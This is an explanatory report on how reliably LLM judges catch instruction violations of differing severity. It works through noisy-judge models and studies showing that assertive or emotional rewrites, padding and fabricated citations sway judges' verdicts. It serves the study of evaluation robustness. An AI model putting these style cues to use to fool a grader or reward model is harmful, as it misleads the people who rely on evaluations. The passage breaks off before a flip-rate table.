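They started with short requests, and GPT-4o added three to five constraints to each. GPT-4o then wrote eight responses to each of the 444 resulting instructions. The researchers paired a response that met every constraint with one that didn't, and grouped the pairs by the number of constraints broken:

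| Constraints broken | Pairs | Researchers' label |
|---|---|---|
| One | 264 | Hard |
| Two | 133 | Normal |
| Three or more | 47 | Simple |

The labels describe how hard the judge's task is, on the assumption that a response with more violations is easier to reject. Peng and colleagues tried to balance the number of violations when they chose the failed responses. They still found only 47 pairs for the last group, which suggests that GPT-4o rarely broke three constraints at once.

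The drawback is that each group contains different instructions. A response has more chances to break three constraints when it is given five than when it is given three, so the last group probably has longer instructions on average. A difference in accuracy between the groups could therefore come from the instructions as well as from the number of violations. Peng and colleagues also checked content and style constraints automatically, which is less dependable than checking a word count that way.

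### The number and the share of constraints broken

Severity can also mean the share of constraints broken, which is how *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* measures it. In IFEval-TweakSet, the number and share of broken constraints always rise together because every prompt has three constraints. In the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, the number of constraints varies, so a response that breaks one may have broken a third of them or only a fifth.

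*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) uses both an all-or-nothing score and the share of constraints met. The all-or-nothing score is zero for every response with a violation, so it doesn't separate minor violations from severe ones. With three constraints, the share is 0.67 for a response that breaks one, 0.33 for two and 0 for three. But a response that breaks two of ten constraints scores 0.80, higher than one that breaks one of three, even though it breaks more constraints.

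The number and share of broken constraints depend on how researchers divide the instruction into constraints. The three keywords in the tax prompt count as a single constraint, so a response that omits all of them breaks one of three constraints. If each keyword were a separate constraint, the same response would break three of five.

Constraints can also depend on each other. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) describes a scoring rule from the benchmark ComplexBench that fails a response on every constraint whose prerequisite it hasn't met. If a user asks for a table with three columns, sorted by date, and the model replies in ordinary paragraphs, its single mistake of not making a table counts as three broken constraints.

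### How far a response misses a constraint

If the limit is 1,000 words, a 1,010-word response and a 3,000-word response each break one constraint. Counting broken constraints treats them as equally severe, although the first is 1% over the limit and the second is 200% over.

Some researchers use finer labels than pass or fail. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, had people label each constraint as met, partly met or not met. Of 653 constraints, the responses met 555, partly met 33 and failed 65, so about a third of the violations were partial. The judges were worst at recognising partly met constraints, which they labelled as met more often than as partly met.

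People can also disagree about what counts as partial compliance. In one item, the user asks for two sentences without the letter "e". The response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The first sentence has no "e" and the second has four. The annotators labelled the constraint as not met, but someone else might have given partial credit for the first sentence.

*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* separates constraints that a response stretched from those it clearly violated. Its LLM judge found 470 unmet constraints and labeled 450 of them as stretched. People were harsher, and 59 of the 106 labels they gave to unmet constraints were for clear violations. The two proportions aren't directly comparable because the judge assessed many more responses, but the gap is large.

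*Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a scoring prompt that requires the judge to score exact formatting as 0 or 1, but allows any score in between for a constraint such as level of detail. Someone still has to decide which way to score a word limit. If the user plans to paste the text into a form that rejects anything over 1,000 words, the form will reject a 1,010-word response just as it would a 3,000-word one. If the user just wants something short, 1,010 words is practically as good as 1,000.

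### How much a constraint matters

*CFBench* (2024) includes a measure that takes the user's priorities into account by dividing requirements into primary and secondary ones. A response that breaks any primary requirement gets 0. If it meets all of them, the researchers calculate

0.5 + 0.5 × A,

where A is the average score on the secondary requirements. The response gets 1 if the result is above 0.8 and 0 otherwise. They based this threshold on user feedback about how much imperfection people tolerate.

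A response therefore needs an A above 0.6 to pass. Suppose an instruction has one primary requirement and five secondary ones. A response that breaks only the primary requirement fails. One that breaks a single secondary requirement has an A of 0.8 and passes, even though it also breaks only one requirement. A response that breaks two secondary requirements has an A of exactly 0.6 and fails.

IFEval-TweakSet does not give some constraints priority over others. In the camera advertisement, its severity levels count missing quotation marks and a missing keyword as one broken constraint each. The quotation marks would take a second to add, but the keyword might matter a great deal if the company's campaign is built around it.

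### Ranking without weights

The Pareto dominance rule in IF-RewardBench gives the same order however much each constraint matters.

Suppose each constraint has a positive weight, and a response's score is the total weight of the constraints it meets. If one response meets every constraint that another meets, plus at least one more, it scores higher whatever the weights are, because each extra constraint adds to its score.

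When neither response dominates the other, the order depends on the weights. For the cat and bees sentences in the earlier example, the difference between the scores is

cat − bees = w(word minimum) + w(letter list) − w(letter limit).

The cat sentence ranks first unless the letter limit matters at least as much as the other two constraints combined. Ranking responses by the share of constraints they meet would put it first, but this assumes that all constraints matter equally. Wen and colleagues rejected this method because it could produce ambiguous preferences.

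In IFEval-TweakSet, a fully compliant response outranks any violating response under the same rule, so ranking accuracy doesn't depend on how the constraints are weighted. The severity levels may depend on the weights, because a response that breaks two constraints is certainly worse than a response that breaks one only if the two include that one.

The ranking rule for IF-RewardBench only uses whether each instruction was met or not met, so it can't account for how far a response misses a limit. If the limit is 1,000 words, a response of 1,010 words and one of 3,000 words both get the label "not met". If their other labels also match, the rule doesn't rank one above the other.

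Severity is harder to compare when the responses also differ on another constraint. Suppose the 3,000-word response has the headings the user asked for and the 1,010-word response doesn't. Both break the word limit, so the longer response ranks first under the labels because it has the headings. But the shorter one is much closer to the limit, and a user could reasonably prefer it. Wen and colleagues had annotators remove pairs like this. Keeping them would have required deciding whether the headings mattered more than the extra 1,990 words.

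## Does accuracy rise as violations become more severe?

Judges generally become more accurate as violations become more severe. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues found this for broken constraints, and studies of essays and school texts suggest the same for differences in quality. But a second violation improves accuracy only if the judge notices it, and judges miss some kinds of violation almost every time.

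### One, two and three broken constraints

The most direct test is the plain-tone half of the IFEval-TweakSet experiment, in which the violating responses were not rewritten to sound assertive. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B ranked each prompt's compliant response against responses meant to break one, two and three constraints, using both pairwise comparison, with results from both response orders combined, and absolute scoring from 1 to 7. In both formats, the judges were told to check every formatting instruction one by one.

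Tripathi and colleagues report that judges correctly identified the compliant response in both formats, especially at the higher severity levels. They plot the accuracies in a bar chart but don't state percentages, so the size of the increase is unclear. The chart omits the study's two smaller judges, which have 3 billion parameters each.

Each severity level has 400 pairs. If a judge's true accuracy were 90%, chance would move the measured accuracy by about three points either way, so the experiment could detect fairly small differences between levels. Ties count as errors, so part of the rise in accuracy may come from judges declaring fewer ties rather than preferring the violating response less often.

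The same two judges were close to chance on IF-RewardBench. Wen and colleagues gave them a checklist and tested them on single requests, the type closest to IFEval-TweakSet, but the judges' F1 scores on violations were only 0.299 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.195 for Qwen2.5-72B. IFEval-TweakSet has simpler constraints and deliberate violations, so its results show how severity affects accuracy when violations are fairly easy to see.

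### A model of a noisy judge

A simple model can explain why accuracy rises and why each extra violation adds less than the one before. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose each broken constraint adds 0.8 to the difference that the judge perceives between the two responses. The judge's perception also includes random noise, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the violating response breaks k constraints, the perceived difference is

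D = 0.8k + noise.

The judge picks the compliant response whenever D is above zero, which has probability Φ(0.8k), where Φ is the normal distribution function. With one violation, the judge makes a mistake only if the noise falls below −0.8, which happens 21% of the time, so accuracy is about 79%. With two violations the noise has to fall below −1.6, and accuracy rises to about 95%. With three it has to fall below −2.4, and accuracy is about 99%.

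*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces pairwise comparison to a 1927 model from psychology, Thurstone's law of comparative judgment. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) applies the closely related Bradley-Terry model to LLM judges. This model gives each response a strength, and the log-odds of a correct verdict equal the difference in strength between the two responses. If one violation gives 79% accuracy, the odds of a correct verdict are about 3.7 to 1. If each further violation lowers strength by the same amount, it multiplies the odds by 3.7 again, which gives 93% accuracy for two violations and 98% for three.

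Both versions assume that every violation adds the same amount, whatever else is wrong with the response. For this to hold, the judge has to notice each violation independently of the others. A different model makes this assumption easier to examine. Suppose the judge either notices a violation, with probability q, or misses it completely. It picks the compliant response if it notices at least one violation and guesses otherwise. If it notices each one independently, its accuracy is

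1 − ½(1 − q)^k.

A q of about 0.58 gives the same 79% for one violation. At the other extreme, the judge may notice either all of a response's violations or none of them, perhaps because it sometimes reads for content and skips the format section. Extra violations then make no difference:

| Constraints broken | Normal noise | Bradley-Terry | Notices each independently | Notices all or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
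| One | 79% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Two | 95% | 93% | 91% | 79% |
| Three | 99% | 98% | 96% | 79% |

Tripathi and colleagues found that accuracy rises as violations become more severe, so the last column can't fully describe their judges. Without the percentages, we can't distinguish between the other three columns.

How much accuracy rises also depends on where it starts. Llama-3.3-70B was right about 53% of the time on IF-RewardBench. In the normal model, a judge with that accuracy on responses with one violation would reach only 59% on responses with three violations that are equally hard to notice.

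The model also assumes constant noise. This is reasonable for IFEval-TweakSet, where every prompt has three constraints, but it may fail when that number varies. If the noise comes from checking the constraints, and each one contributes an equal and independent amount, going from three constraints to 12 doubles the standard deviation and lowers accuracy on a single violation from 79% to 66%. This would fit Wen and colleagues' finding that judges do worse on instructions with more constraints. Lee and colleagues, who tested judges on individual constraints in MCJudgeBench, also report that reliability varies with the number and type of constraints.

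### Violations that judges rarely notice

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges notice different kinds of flaws. Its benchmark, FBI, has 2,400 altered answers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers and most of the alterations, and graduate students checked the flawed answers. In 516 cases the change was deliberately harmless. Among the other 1,884 answers, 379 break an instruction, and the rest contain factual errors, faulty reasoning or poor writing.

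The five judges, all from 2024 or earlier, missed the drop in quality more than half the time on average. FBI sorts damage by kind and not by degree, so it can't show whether accuracy rises with severity. It does test the assumption that every violation is equally noticeable. The table shows GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on broken instructions when it compared each pair in both orders and the prompt named the quality to assess:

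| Damage | Pairs | Chose the original | Chose the damaged answer | Tie | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does more than asked | 50 | 40 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Does less than asked | 100 | 57 | 0 | 11 | 32 |
| Ignores format or other constraints | 99 | 53 | 0 | 13 | 33 |
| Ignores the requested sequence | 49 | 5 | 0 | 23 | 21 |
| Makes wrong assumptions | 81 | 2 | 62 | 4 | 13 |
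| All broken instructions | 379 | 157 | 64 | 54 | 104 |

GPT-4-Turbo caught 80% of the answers that did more than the user asked, but only 10% of those that ignored a requested sequence. It usually preferred answers damaged by wrong assumptions about the instruction, possibly because the additions made them look more thorough. A response that ignores a requested sequence and also makes wrong assumptions is worse than one that breaks a single format rule, but GPT-4-Turbo would probably be less likely to reject it.

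The 59% miss rate for broken instructions partly reflects strict scoring, because Doddapaneni and colleagues count ties and verdicts that change with answer order as misses. In the 298 pairs that don't involve wrong assumptions, GPT-4-Turbo chose the original answer in both orders in 155 (52%) and the damaged answer in both orders in only two. Counting ties and changed verdicts as half correct raises its accuracy to about 76%. For most kinds of broken instruction, then, GPT-4-Turbo was more often undecided than wrong.

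The judge did better on some other kinds of damage. With the same prompting method, it missed 27% of the reasoning errors, 44% of the factual errors and 64% of the flaws in long-form writing. An average over the whole benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how well a judge detects broken instructions.

A judge can also report a violation without penalising it. In a separate test, GPT-4-Turbo scored each answer alone and explained its score. It failed to lower the score for 217 of the 379 answers that broke an instruction. Doddapaneni and colleagues then had another model search the explanations, and it found a reported mistake in 36 of the 217 cases.

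Judges may also disagree with people about which errors are serious. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compares quality scores for 64 texts with different types of error.

People scored texts with colour errors about 20 points lower than the baseline, while GPT-4o scored them 2 points higher, which could be chance. For gender errors, people scored the texts 28 points lower than the baseline and GPT-4o scored them 9 points lower. These texts break no instructions, but the result gives reason to doubt that a judge weighs each violation as a user would.

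### Minor and major damage to other texts

Several studies vary the degree of damage without breaking an instruction. In *DHP Benchmark*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) damaged summaries, story endings, answers and translations, often at two strengths. For a news summary of about 340 characters, the minor version deleted 10 characters and the major version deleted 50. Another type of damage shuffled two sentences in the minor version and all of them in the major version.

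Judges scored the original and damaged texts separately, using 100 texts from each dataset. The researchers tested whether the original texts scored higher and converted the p-value into a discernment score, log₀.₀₅(p). A score of 1 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, and a score of 2 to 0.0025. Most judges averaged above 1, but the published scores combine minor and major damage, so they don't show whether major damage was easier to detect. A score of 1 also doesn't require much accuracy. In a simpler test that only counts wins, a judge would reach it by scoring the original higher in 59 of 100 pairs.

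*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) also combines the results for two severities, 0.3 and 0.6. For one kind of damage, these settings remove the last 30% or 60% of an answer's sentences. The judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, preferred the undamaged answer 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili, excluding ties. With only ten original answers per language, separate figures for each severity would be imprecise. For padding, the two severities are identical under the published formula, which adds ⌈s(0.5 + s)⌉ repeated sentences at severity s, or one sentence at both 0.3 and 0.6.

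*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence from a test with student essays. One model wrote new essays to match each score from 1 to 6, and a second model checked the scores. GPT-4o gave the intended score 77% of the time, with an average error of 0.23 points, so nearly all its misses were by a single point. The same was true of Llama 4 Maverick, which gave the intended score 71% of the time, with an average error of 0.29. A judge with errors this small can rank two essays one level apart in the wrong order, but is unlikely to do so when they are three levels apart.

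Two other tests by Dev and colleagues seem to contradict this trend. In one, a model rewrote responses to clearly violate a safety rubric, and four judges labeled them correctly only 63% of the time on average on one benchmark and 50% on another. In the other, the researchers inserted subtle violations into 16 logs of AI agents, and three judges caught 14 while Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. The tests used different tasks and rubrics, and the 50% comes from only ten examples, so the results can't show that subtle violations are easier to catch. The examples may also have differed in quality, because people corrected 14 of the 16 agent logs but accepted the rewritten responses without edits.

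### Small and large differences in quality

Brocai and Becker measured how often judges gave the same verdict when the order of two texts was reversed. They used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human scores. The table shows this consistency for the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences in human ratings and the quarter with the largest:

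| Judge | School texts, smallest | School texts, largest | Essays, smallest | Essays, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 74% | 85% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 77% | 94% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 65% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 78% | 95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 19% | 53% |

Every judge was more consistent when the difference was larger. Consistency sets an upper limit on accuracy, because one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong. A judge with consistency c can therefore be right at most (1 + c)/2 of the time. For GPT-5.4-mini on school texts, the limit is 83% for the smallest differences and 98% for the largest. Its actual accuracy could be lower, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

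Consistency on the largest differences also predicted how closely a judge's overall ranking matched the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset. For the smallest differences, the correlation was only 0.25. This may be because, under the Bradley-Terry model with the invented numbers above, a judge errs about one time in five when a response breaks one constraint, but only about one time in 50 when it breaks three. Preferring a response with three broken constraints is therefore much stronger evidence of a faulty judge than overlooking a single violation.

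## What happens when the violating response sounds more assertive?

In the other half of the IFEval-TweakSet experiment, Tripathi and colleagues found that two open models from 2024 made many more mistakes in pairwise comparison when the violating response sounded assertive, especially when it broke only one or two constraints. When the same models scored each response alone, their accuracy hardly changed. These results may not carry over to judges from 2026, which also react to style but punish some features that an older judge rewarded.

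### The rewriting prompt

Tripathi and colleagues made violating responses more assertive by having GPT-4 rewrite them to sound authoritative and persuasive and leave no room for doubt. They told GPT-4 not to change any facts or figures or correct any mistakes.

They also used this prompt with a different model on MT-bench, where one question asks how many people boarded a bus at the terminal. The right answer is 38, but the original response gives 15. The rewritten response keeps the mistake and calls it "indisputable" that 15 people boarded.

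None of the prompt's rules requires GPT-4 to preserve formatting, so it could follow all of them and still break a constraint, as it did in the camera and Arctic examples. A rewrite can also repair a violation. The original Arctic response has nine words in capitals, and the assertive version has 22. If an instruction required a minimum number of capitalised words and the plain violating response had too few, an assertive rewrite might add enough to comply. If that was the only violation, a tie would then be the right verdict.

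### The effect on accuracy

Tripathi and colleagues rewrote only the violating responses. The pairwise prompt includes instructions for the judge to ignore position, length and the assistants' names, but nothing about tone.

When the violating response was assertive, accuracy fell sharply in pairwise comparison, particularly at Severity-1 and Severity-2, but stayed about level in absolute scoring. The chart has no percentages, so it is unclear whether pairwise accuracy fell below 50%. Ties count as errors, but these judges rarely declare ties in pairwise comparison, so in most of the new errors the judge probably preferred the violating response.

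The similar pattern at the first two levels may partly reflect faulty Severity-2 labels like the one in the camera example.

### Adding tone to the noise model

The model of a noisy judge from the previous section can include tone. Suppose an assertive tone adds a bonus of 1 to the judge's impression of the violating response. This is another invented number, and it makes the tone worth as much as 1.25 broken constraints. The difference that the judge perceives in favour of the compliant response becomes

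D = 0.8k − 1 + noise,

and the judge picks the compliant response with probability Φ(0.8k − 1). With one violation, the average difference is now −0.2, so the judge prefers the violating response slightly more often than not. With three violations it is still 1.4, and the judge is usually right.

Tone might also work in another way. Instead of adding a bonus, it might sometimes make the judge ignore the format altogether and pick the assertive response whatever it breaks. If this happened 47% of the time, accuracy on one violation would again be 42%, but the other two rows would look different:

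| Constraints broken | Plain tone | Tone adds a bonus of 1 | Tone alone decides 47% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 79% | 42% | 42% |
| Two | 95% | 73% | 50% |
| Three | 99% | 92% | 53% |

If an assertive tone adds a bonus to a response's score, the judge's accuracy falls by 37 points at the first level of severity, 22 at the second and 7 at the third. If tone alone sometimes decides the ranking, the fall grows with severity, from 37 points to 46. Tripathi and colleagues saw the largest falls at the lower levels, which fits the bonus explanation better. Their judges seem to weigh tone against violations, so a severe enough violation can still outweigh an assertive tone.

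Another set of experiments suggests that irrelevant features mostly change close decisions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. In most of the tests, an irrelevant change reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those it had given a probability above 0.9. However, rewriting a response in an emotional tone or adding an invented citation to the better response reversed even confident verdicts.

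For absolute scoring, the bonus must be close to zero. An experiment with 400 pairs would clearly show a bonus of 1, but it could easily miss a bonus of 0.1, which would lower accuracy on one violation from 79% to 76%.

### People and assertive answers

People also trust assertive answers too much, but mainly when they check facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer requests either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and with uncertainty. The rewriting prompt for IFEval-TweakSet asks for the same three qualities. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, another rated its overall quality, and a third rated its assertiveness. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

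The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They also overlooked more cases where an assertive answer misrepresented information from the request. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

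Hosking and colleagues also had the crowdworkers mark formatting errors, which included any failure to meet a format or length requirement in the prompt. These errors are the closest match to the violations in IFEval-TweakSet, and tone had no significant effect on how often the crowdworkers reported them. This is probably because a reader can quickly see whether an answer uses bullet points, while checking a fact takes research, so tone may matter most when the real criterion is hard to check.

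If so, the LLM judges may have given weight to tone because they had trouble checking the format. This is plausible because the same two models missed many violations on IF-RewardBench even with a checklist, but no one has tested it directly. The human result also gives no reason to expect people to make the judges' mistakes on IFEval-TweakSet.

Assertive answers also received higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may sound more confident. But if people reward assertiveness, models trained on their preferences may learn to produce it. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, was more assertive than other models whose answers received the same quality ratings. They call this preliminary evidence, because the models also differed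 in other ways.

### Assertive summaries with the same content

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether tone sways judges when neither response is better. Five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries of the same document. As in most of the paper's tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content. In a sample of 100 pairs, one person judged 94 to be ties and another judged 92. The researchers then rewrote one summary to sound more assertive, without changing its facts, and measured how many of the judges' verdicts moved towards it.

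With a simple prompt, judges chose the assertive summary 4 to 11 percentage points more often, depending on the judge. When the prompt asked them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the increase was larger, at 8 to 14 points. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that judges rate assertive text higher on criteria such as fluency. Listing criteria in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that tone won't affect the verdict. The pairwise prompt for IFEval-TweakSet asks the judge to check the formatting instructions one by one, and tone still lowered accuracy.

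The shift was only 0 to 2 points when the judge had to write notes with supporting quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone. But this procedure also produced ties in 82% to 94% of comparisons before the researchers changed the tone. A tie is correct for equivalent summaries, but it would count as an error when only one response complies.

The noise model can be used to estimate roughly how large a bonus for tone would produce these shifts. When neither response breaks an instruction, a judge picks the assertive one with probability Φ(b), where b is the bonus. If a judge without a position bias starts from an even split, a shift of 4 points implies a bonus of about 0.1, and a shift of 11 points implies about 0.28. A bonus of 1 would have moved the verdicts by 34 points. When the assertive response breaks one constraint, bonuses of 0.1 and 0.28 would lower accuracy from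 79% to 76% and 70%, respectively.

These judges therefore seem to reward assertiveness much less than assumed in the illustration. The comparison is loose because the judges differ and judging summaries is a different task from checking formats. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. If each judge made 1,000 comparisons in this test, as in their other tests, chance could explain most of a 4-point shift but not most of an 11-point one.

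### Newer judges and confident factual errors

No published study appears to have repeated the severity test with an assertive tone on judges from 2026. The nearest test uses factual questions. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, took 500 pairs of correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They had a language model rewrite the incorrect answers with phrases like "It is definitively established that" and the correct ones with phrases like "It is possible that". With an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

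Yin and colleagues don't report accuracy on the original answers, so some of these errors may have nothing to do with tone. Even if tone caused all of them, it misled Gemma 4 on only about 7% of the pairs. Accuracy fell much further when the incorrect answers cited fabricated studies and institutions, to 78.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0% for Gemma 4.

The high accuracy with a confident tone is encouraging, but the difference between the two responses is large when the judge has the right answer. This resembles the noise model's case of a response with three violations, where tone does little harm. Accuracy could be much lower when a response breaks one formatting constraint and is otherwise as good as its competitor.

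### Emotional tone in judges from 2026

Lukassen and colleagues also tested seven LLM judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026. They used CALM, a collection of tests that change one feature of a comparison and record whether the verdict changes. All their tests are pairwise. A judge may also change its verdict when given the same prompt again, so they sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after the alteration. A judge that changes 30 of 100 verdicts after an alteration and 10 on repetition scores 20.

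The table shows this score for swapping the two responses, padding one of them with redundant text, and rewriting one in an emotional tone:

| Judge | Swapped order | Padding on the worse response | Padding on the better response | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 37 | 16 | 7 | 17 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 21 | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) | 3 | 3 | 19 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | 3 | 1 | 14 | 29 |
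| Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) | 1 | 1 | 13 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 6 | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | 6 | 1 | 17 | 35 |

Position bias has nearly disappeared from the newer judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded responses, so padding did the most harm when it was on the worse response. The judges from 2026 penalize padding, so it now does the most harm on the better one. Emotional tone affects all five of these judges more strongly than it affected GPT-3.5 Turbo, and at least about as strongly as it affected GPT-4o.

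Emotional tone is not the same as assertiveness, however. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the responses to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and a fearful response probably sounds less confident than the original. One angry solution to a problem about car prices begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" The judges also had to consider helpfulness and other general qualities, so marking down a rude answer may be reasonable. By contrast, the IFEval-TweakSet prompt limits the judge to formatting, so tone should have no effect.

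The rewrites may also have changed more than the tone. Both responses in these pairs reach the right answer, and the better one is better mainly because it is clearer and more coherent. An emotional rewrite can easily make it less clear. Lukassen and colleagues found that some rewrites changed almost every LLM judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. Some pairs may be hard for any judge, or some rewrites may have made the response worse.

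All seven LLM judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested chose the better response less often when it had an emotional tone. Even if the judges were penalizing the tone itself, a judge that penalizes anger could still favor a confident response.

### Which response carries the cue

A judge that penalizes a cue, such as padding or a citation, can look robust if researchers add the cue only to the worse response. Lukassen and colleagues explain that the cue gives such a judge another reason to reject that response, so its bias causes mistakes only when the cue is on the better response. A judge that rewards the cue, by contrast, makes more mistakes when the cue is on the worse response.

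The noise model shows how large the difference can be. The table gives accuracy when the violating response breaks one constraint:

| Judge's reaction to an assertive tone | Only the violating response is assertive | Only the compliant response is assertive |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards it (bonus of 1) | 42% | 96% |
| Ignores it | 79% | 79% |
| Punishes it (penalty of 1) | 96% | 42% |

The judge that penalizes assertiveness would usually reject a compliant response that sounded assertive if the competing response was plain and broke only one constraint. Yet a researcher who ran only the test in the middle column would conclude that this judge was the best of the three, more accurate even than the judge that ignores tone.

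Real judges show the same pattern. When Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to the worse responses, the typical typed decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. When they added the citations to the better responses, its accuracy fell to 41%. The model favored responses without the citations in both cases, so the higher accuracy didn't mean that it had become better at judging quality.

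Emotional tone also swayed the five LLM judges from 2026. Changing the tone of the better response reduced its share of the verdicts by 55 to 77 percentage points. Changing the tone of the worse response shifted its share by only 1 to 4 points, because the judges almost never chose it to begin with. Testing only the worse responses would therefore have made all five judges look almost unaffected by emotional tone.

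Tripathi and colleagues put the assertive tone only on the worse response. This doesn't weaken their finding about pairwise comparison, because a judge that penalized assertiveness would have become more accurate. But it leaves two possible explanations for why the accuracy of absolute scoring stayed level. The judges may have ignored the tone, or they may have penalized it on responses they were already scoring lower.

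Other evidence suggests that these judges don't penalize assertiveness heavily. When both responses were compliant and only one was assertive, the judges usually gave them the same score under absolute scoring. A large penalty should also have raised accuracy at Severity-1, unless accuracy was already close to 100%. Newer judges may be different. They penalize padding, and if they also penalize assertiveness, they would do well on IFEval-TweakSet but still reject good responses for their tone.

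The test by Yin and colleagues has the same limitation, because the incorrect answer was always the confident one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.0%, so a confident tone seldom made it choose a false answer, but the test didn't measure how often it would reject a true answer for sounding too confident.

### Other limits of the experiment

The severity test covers only Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024. Tripathi and colleagues left out OpenAI's models because those models had a strong position bias and the researchers couldn't see the token probabilities needed to correct for it. They had also used OpenAI's models to write and rewrite the responses, which might have biased a judge from the same family. Assertiveness was the only distractor they combined with severity, and formatting was the only criterion. The results might differ for flattering or long-winded responses, or for constraints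 on content.

Changes in compliance are probably not the main cause of the fall in pairwise accuracy. Both formats used the same rewritten responses. If the rewrites had often repaired violations, absolute scoring should also have become less accurate, because fewer of those responses would have deserved lower scores, but its accuracy stayed about level. Rewrites that added violations would have made the task easier, so an assertive tone may reduce accuracy more than the experiment suggests.

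The experiment also had no neutral rewrite for comparison. The plain violating responses are first drafts, while GPT-4 revised the assertive ones, so some of the effect could come from better writing rather than confidence. Lukassen and colleagues used a similar control in a test of social bias. They added a note naming one assistant's identity, such as "Black" or "Female", and compared its effect with that of a note naming a "Software engineer". The typed decision models changed about as many verdicts in both cases, so the identity itself seemed to make little difference. A neutral revision of each violating response would similarly show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from assertiveness.

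## Why does tone mislead pairwise comparison more than absolute scoring?

The usual explanation is that a judge comparing two similar responses reacts to whatever differs between them, which is often only the style. A judge scoring a single response has no other response to contrast it with. Several experiments fit this explanation, but absolute scoring may also look robust because its scale is too coarse to register small effects of tone or quality. Most of the results from Tripathi and colleagues fit both explanations, and only their severity test helps much to distinguish them.

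### Equally compliant responses

In another part of the IFEval-TweakSet experiment, Tripathi and colleagues had judges compare each prompt's compliant response with a rewritten version that was supposed to comply equally well. GPT-4 made one version assertive, one prolix (wordy and elaborate) and one sycophantic (flattering and overly agreeable). The judges were to assess only the format, so the right verdict was a tie. The table shows how often they gave one:

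| Judge | Ties, pairwise comparison | Ties, absolute scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |

When comparing responses directly, the judges almost always picked a winner, and they tended to choose the rewritten version. Assertiveness swayed the two larger models most, while the smaller ones often favored wordiness. Llama-3.3-70B also favored flattery more than the 3-billion-parameter Llama did.

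A tie in pairwise comparison requires the judge to declare one, but in absolute scoring a tie occurs whenever two separately scored responses get the same score. This will happen often if most compliant responses get a 6 or a 7. A judge that gave every response a 7 without reading any of them would be right about every pair that should tie. The tie rates therefore favor absolute scoring only if the same judge also gives different scores to responses that differ in compliance.

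Newer judges can have a similar weakness in pairwise comparison. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added source titles, citation markers and similar decoration to one of two answers with the same content. The judges could declare a tie, but on 200 multi-step reasoning questions, GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length alone did not explain the preference, and naming sources had one of the strongest effects. In their explanations, the judges often called the decorated answer better supported or easier to verify.

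### Flip rates on MT-bench

Tripathi and colleagues also tested the judges on answers to MT-bench's open-ended questions. Each judge first compared two answers as they stood. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the answer that the judge had ranked lower, and the judge compared the pair again. If it now preferred the rewritten answer, the researchers counted a flip. These are the flip rates, in percent:

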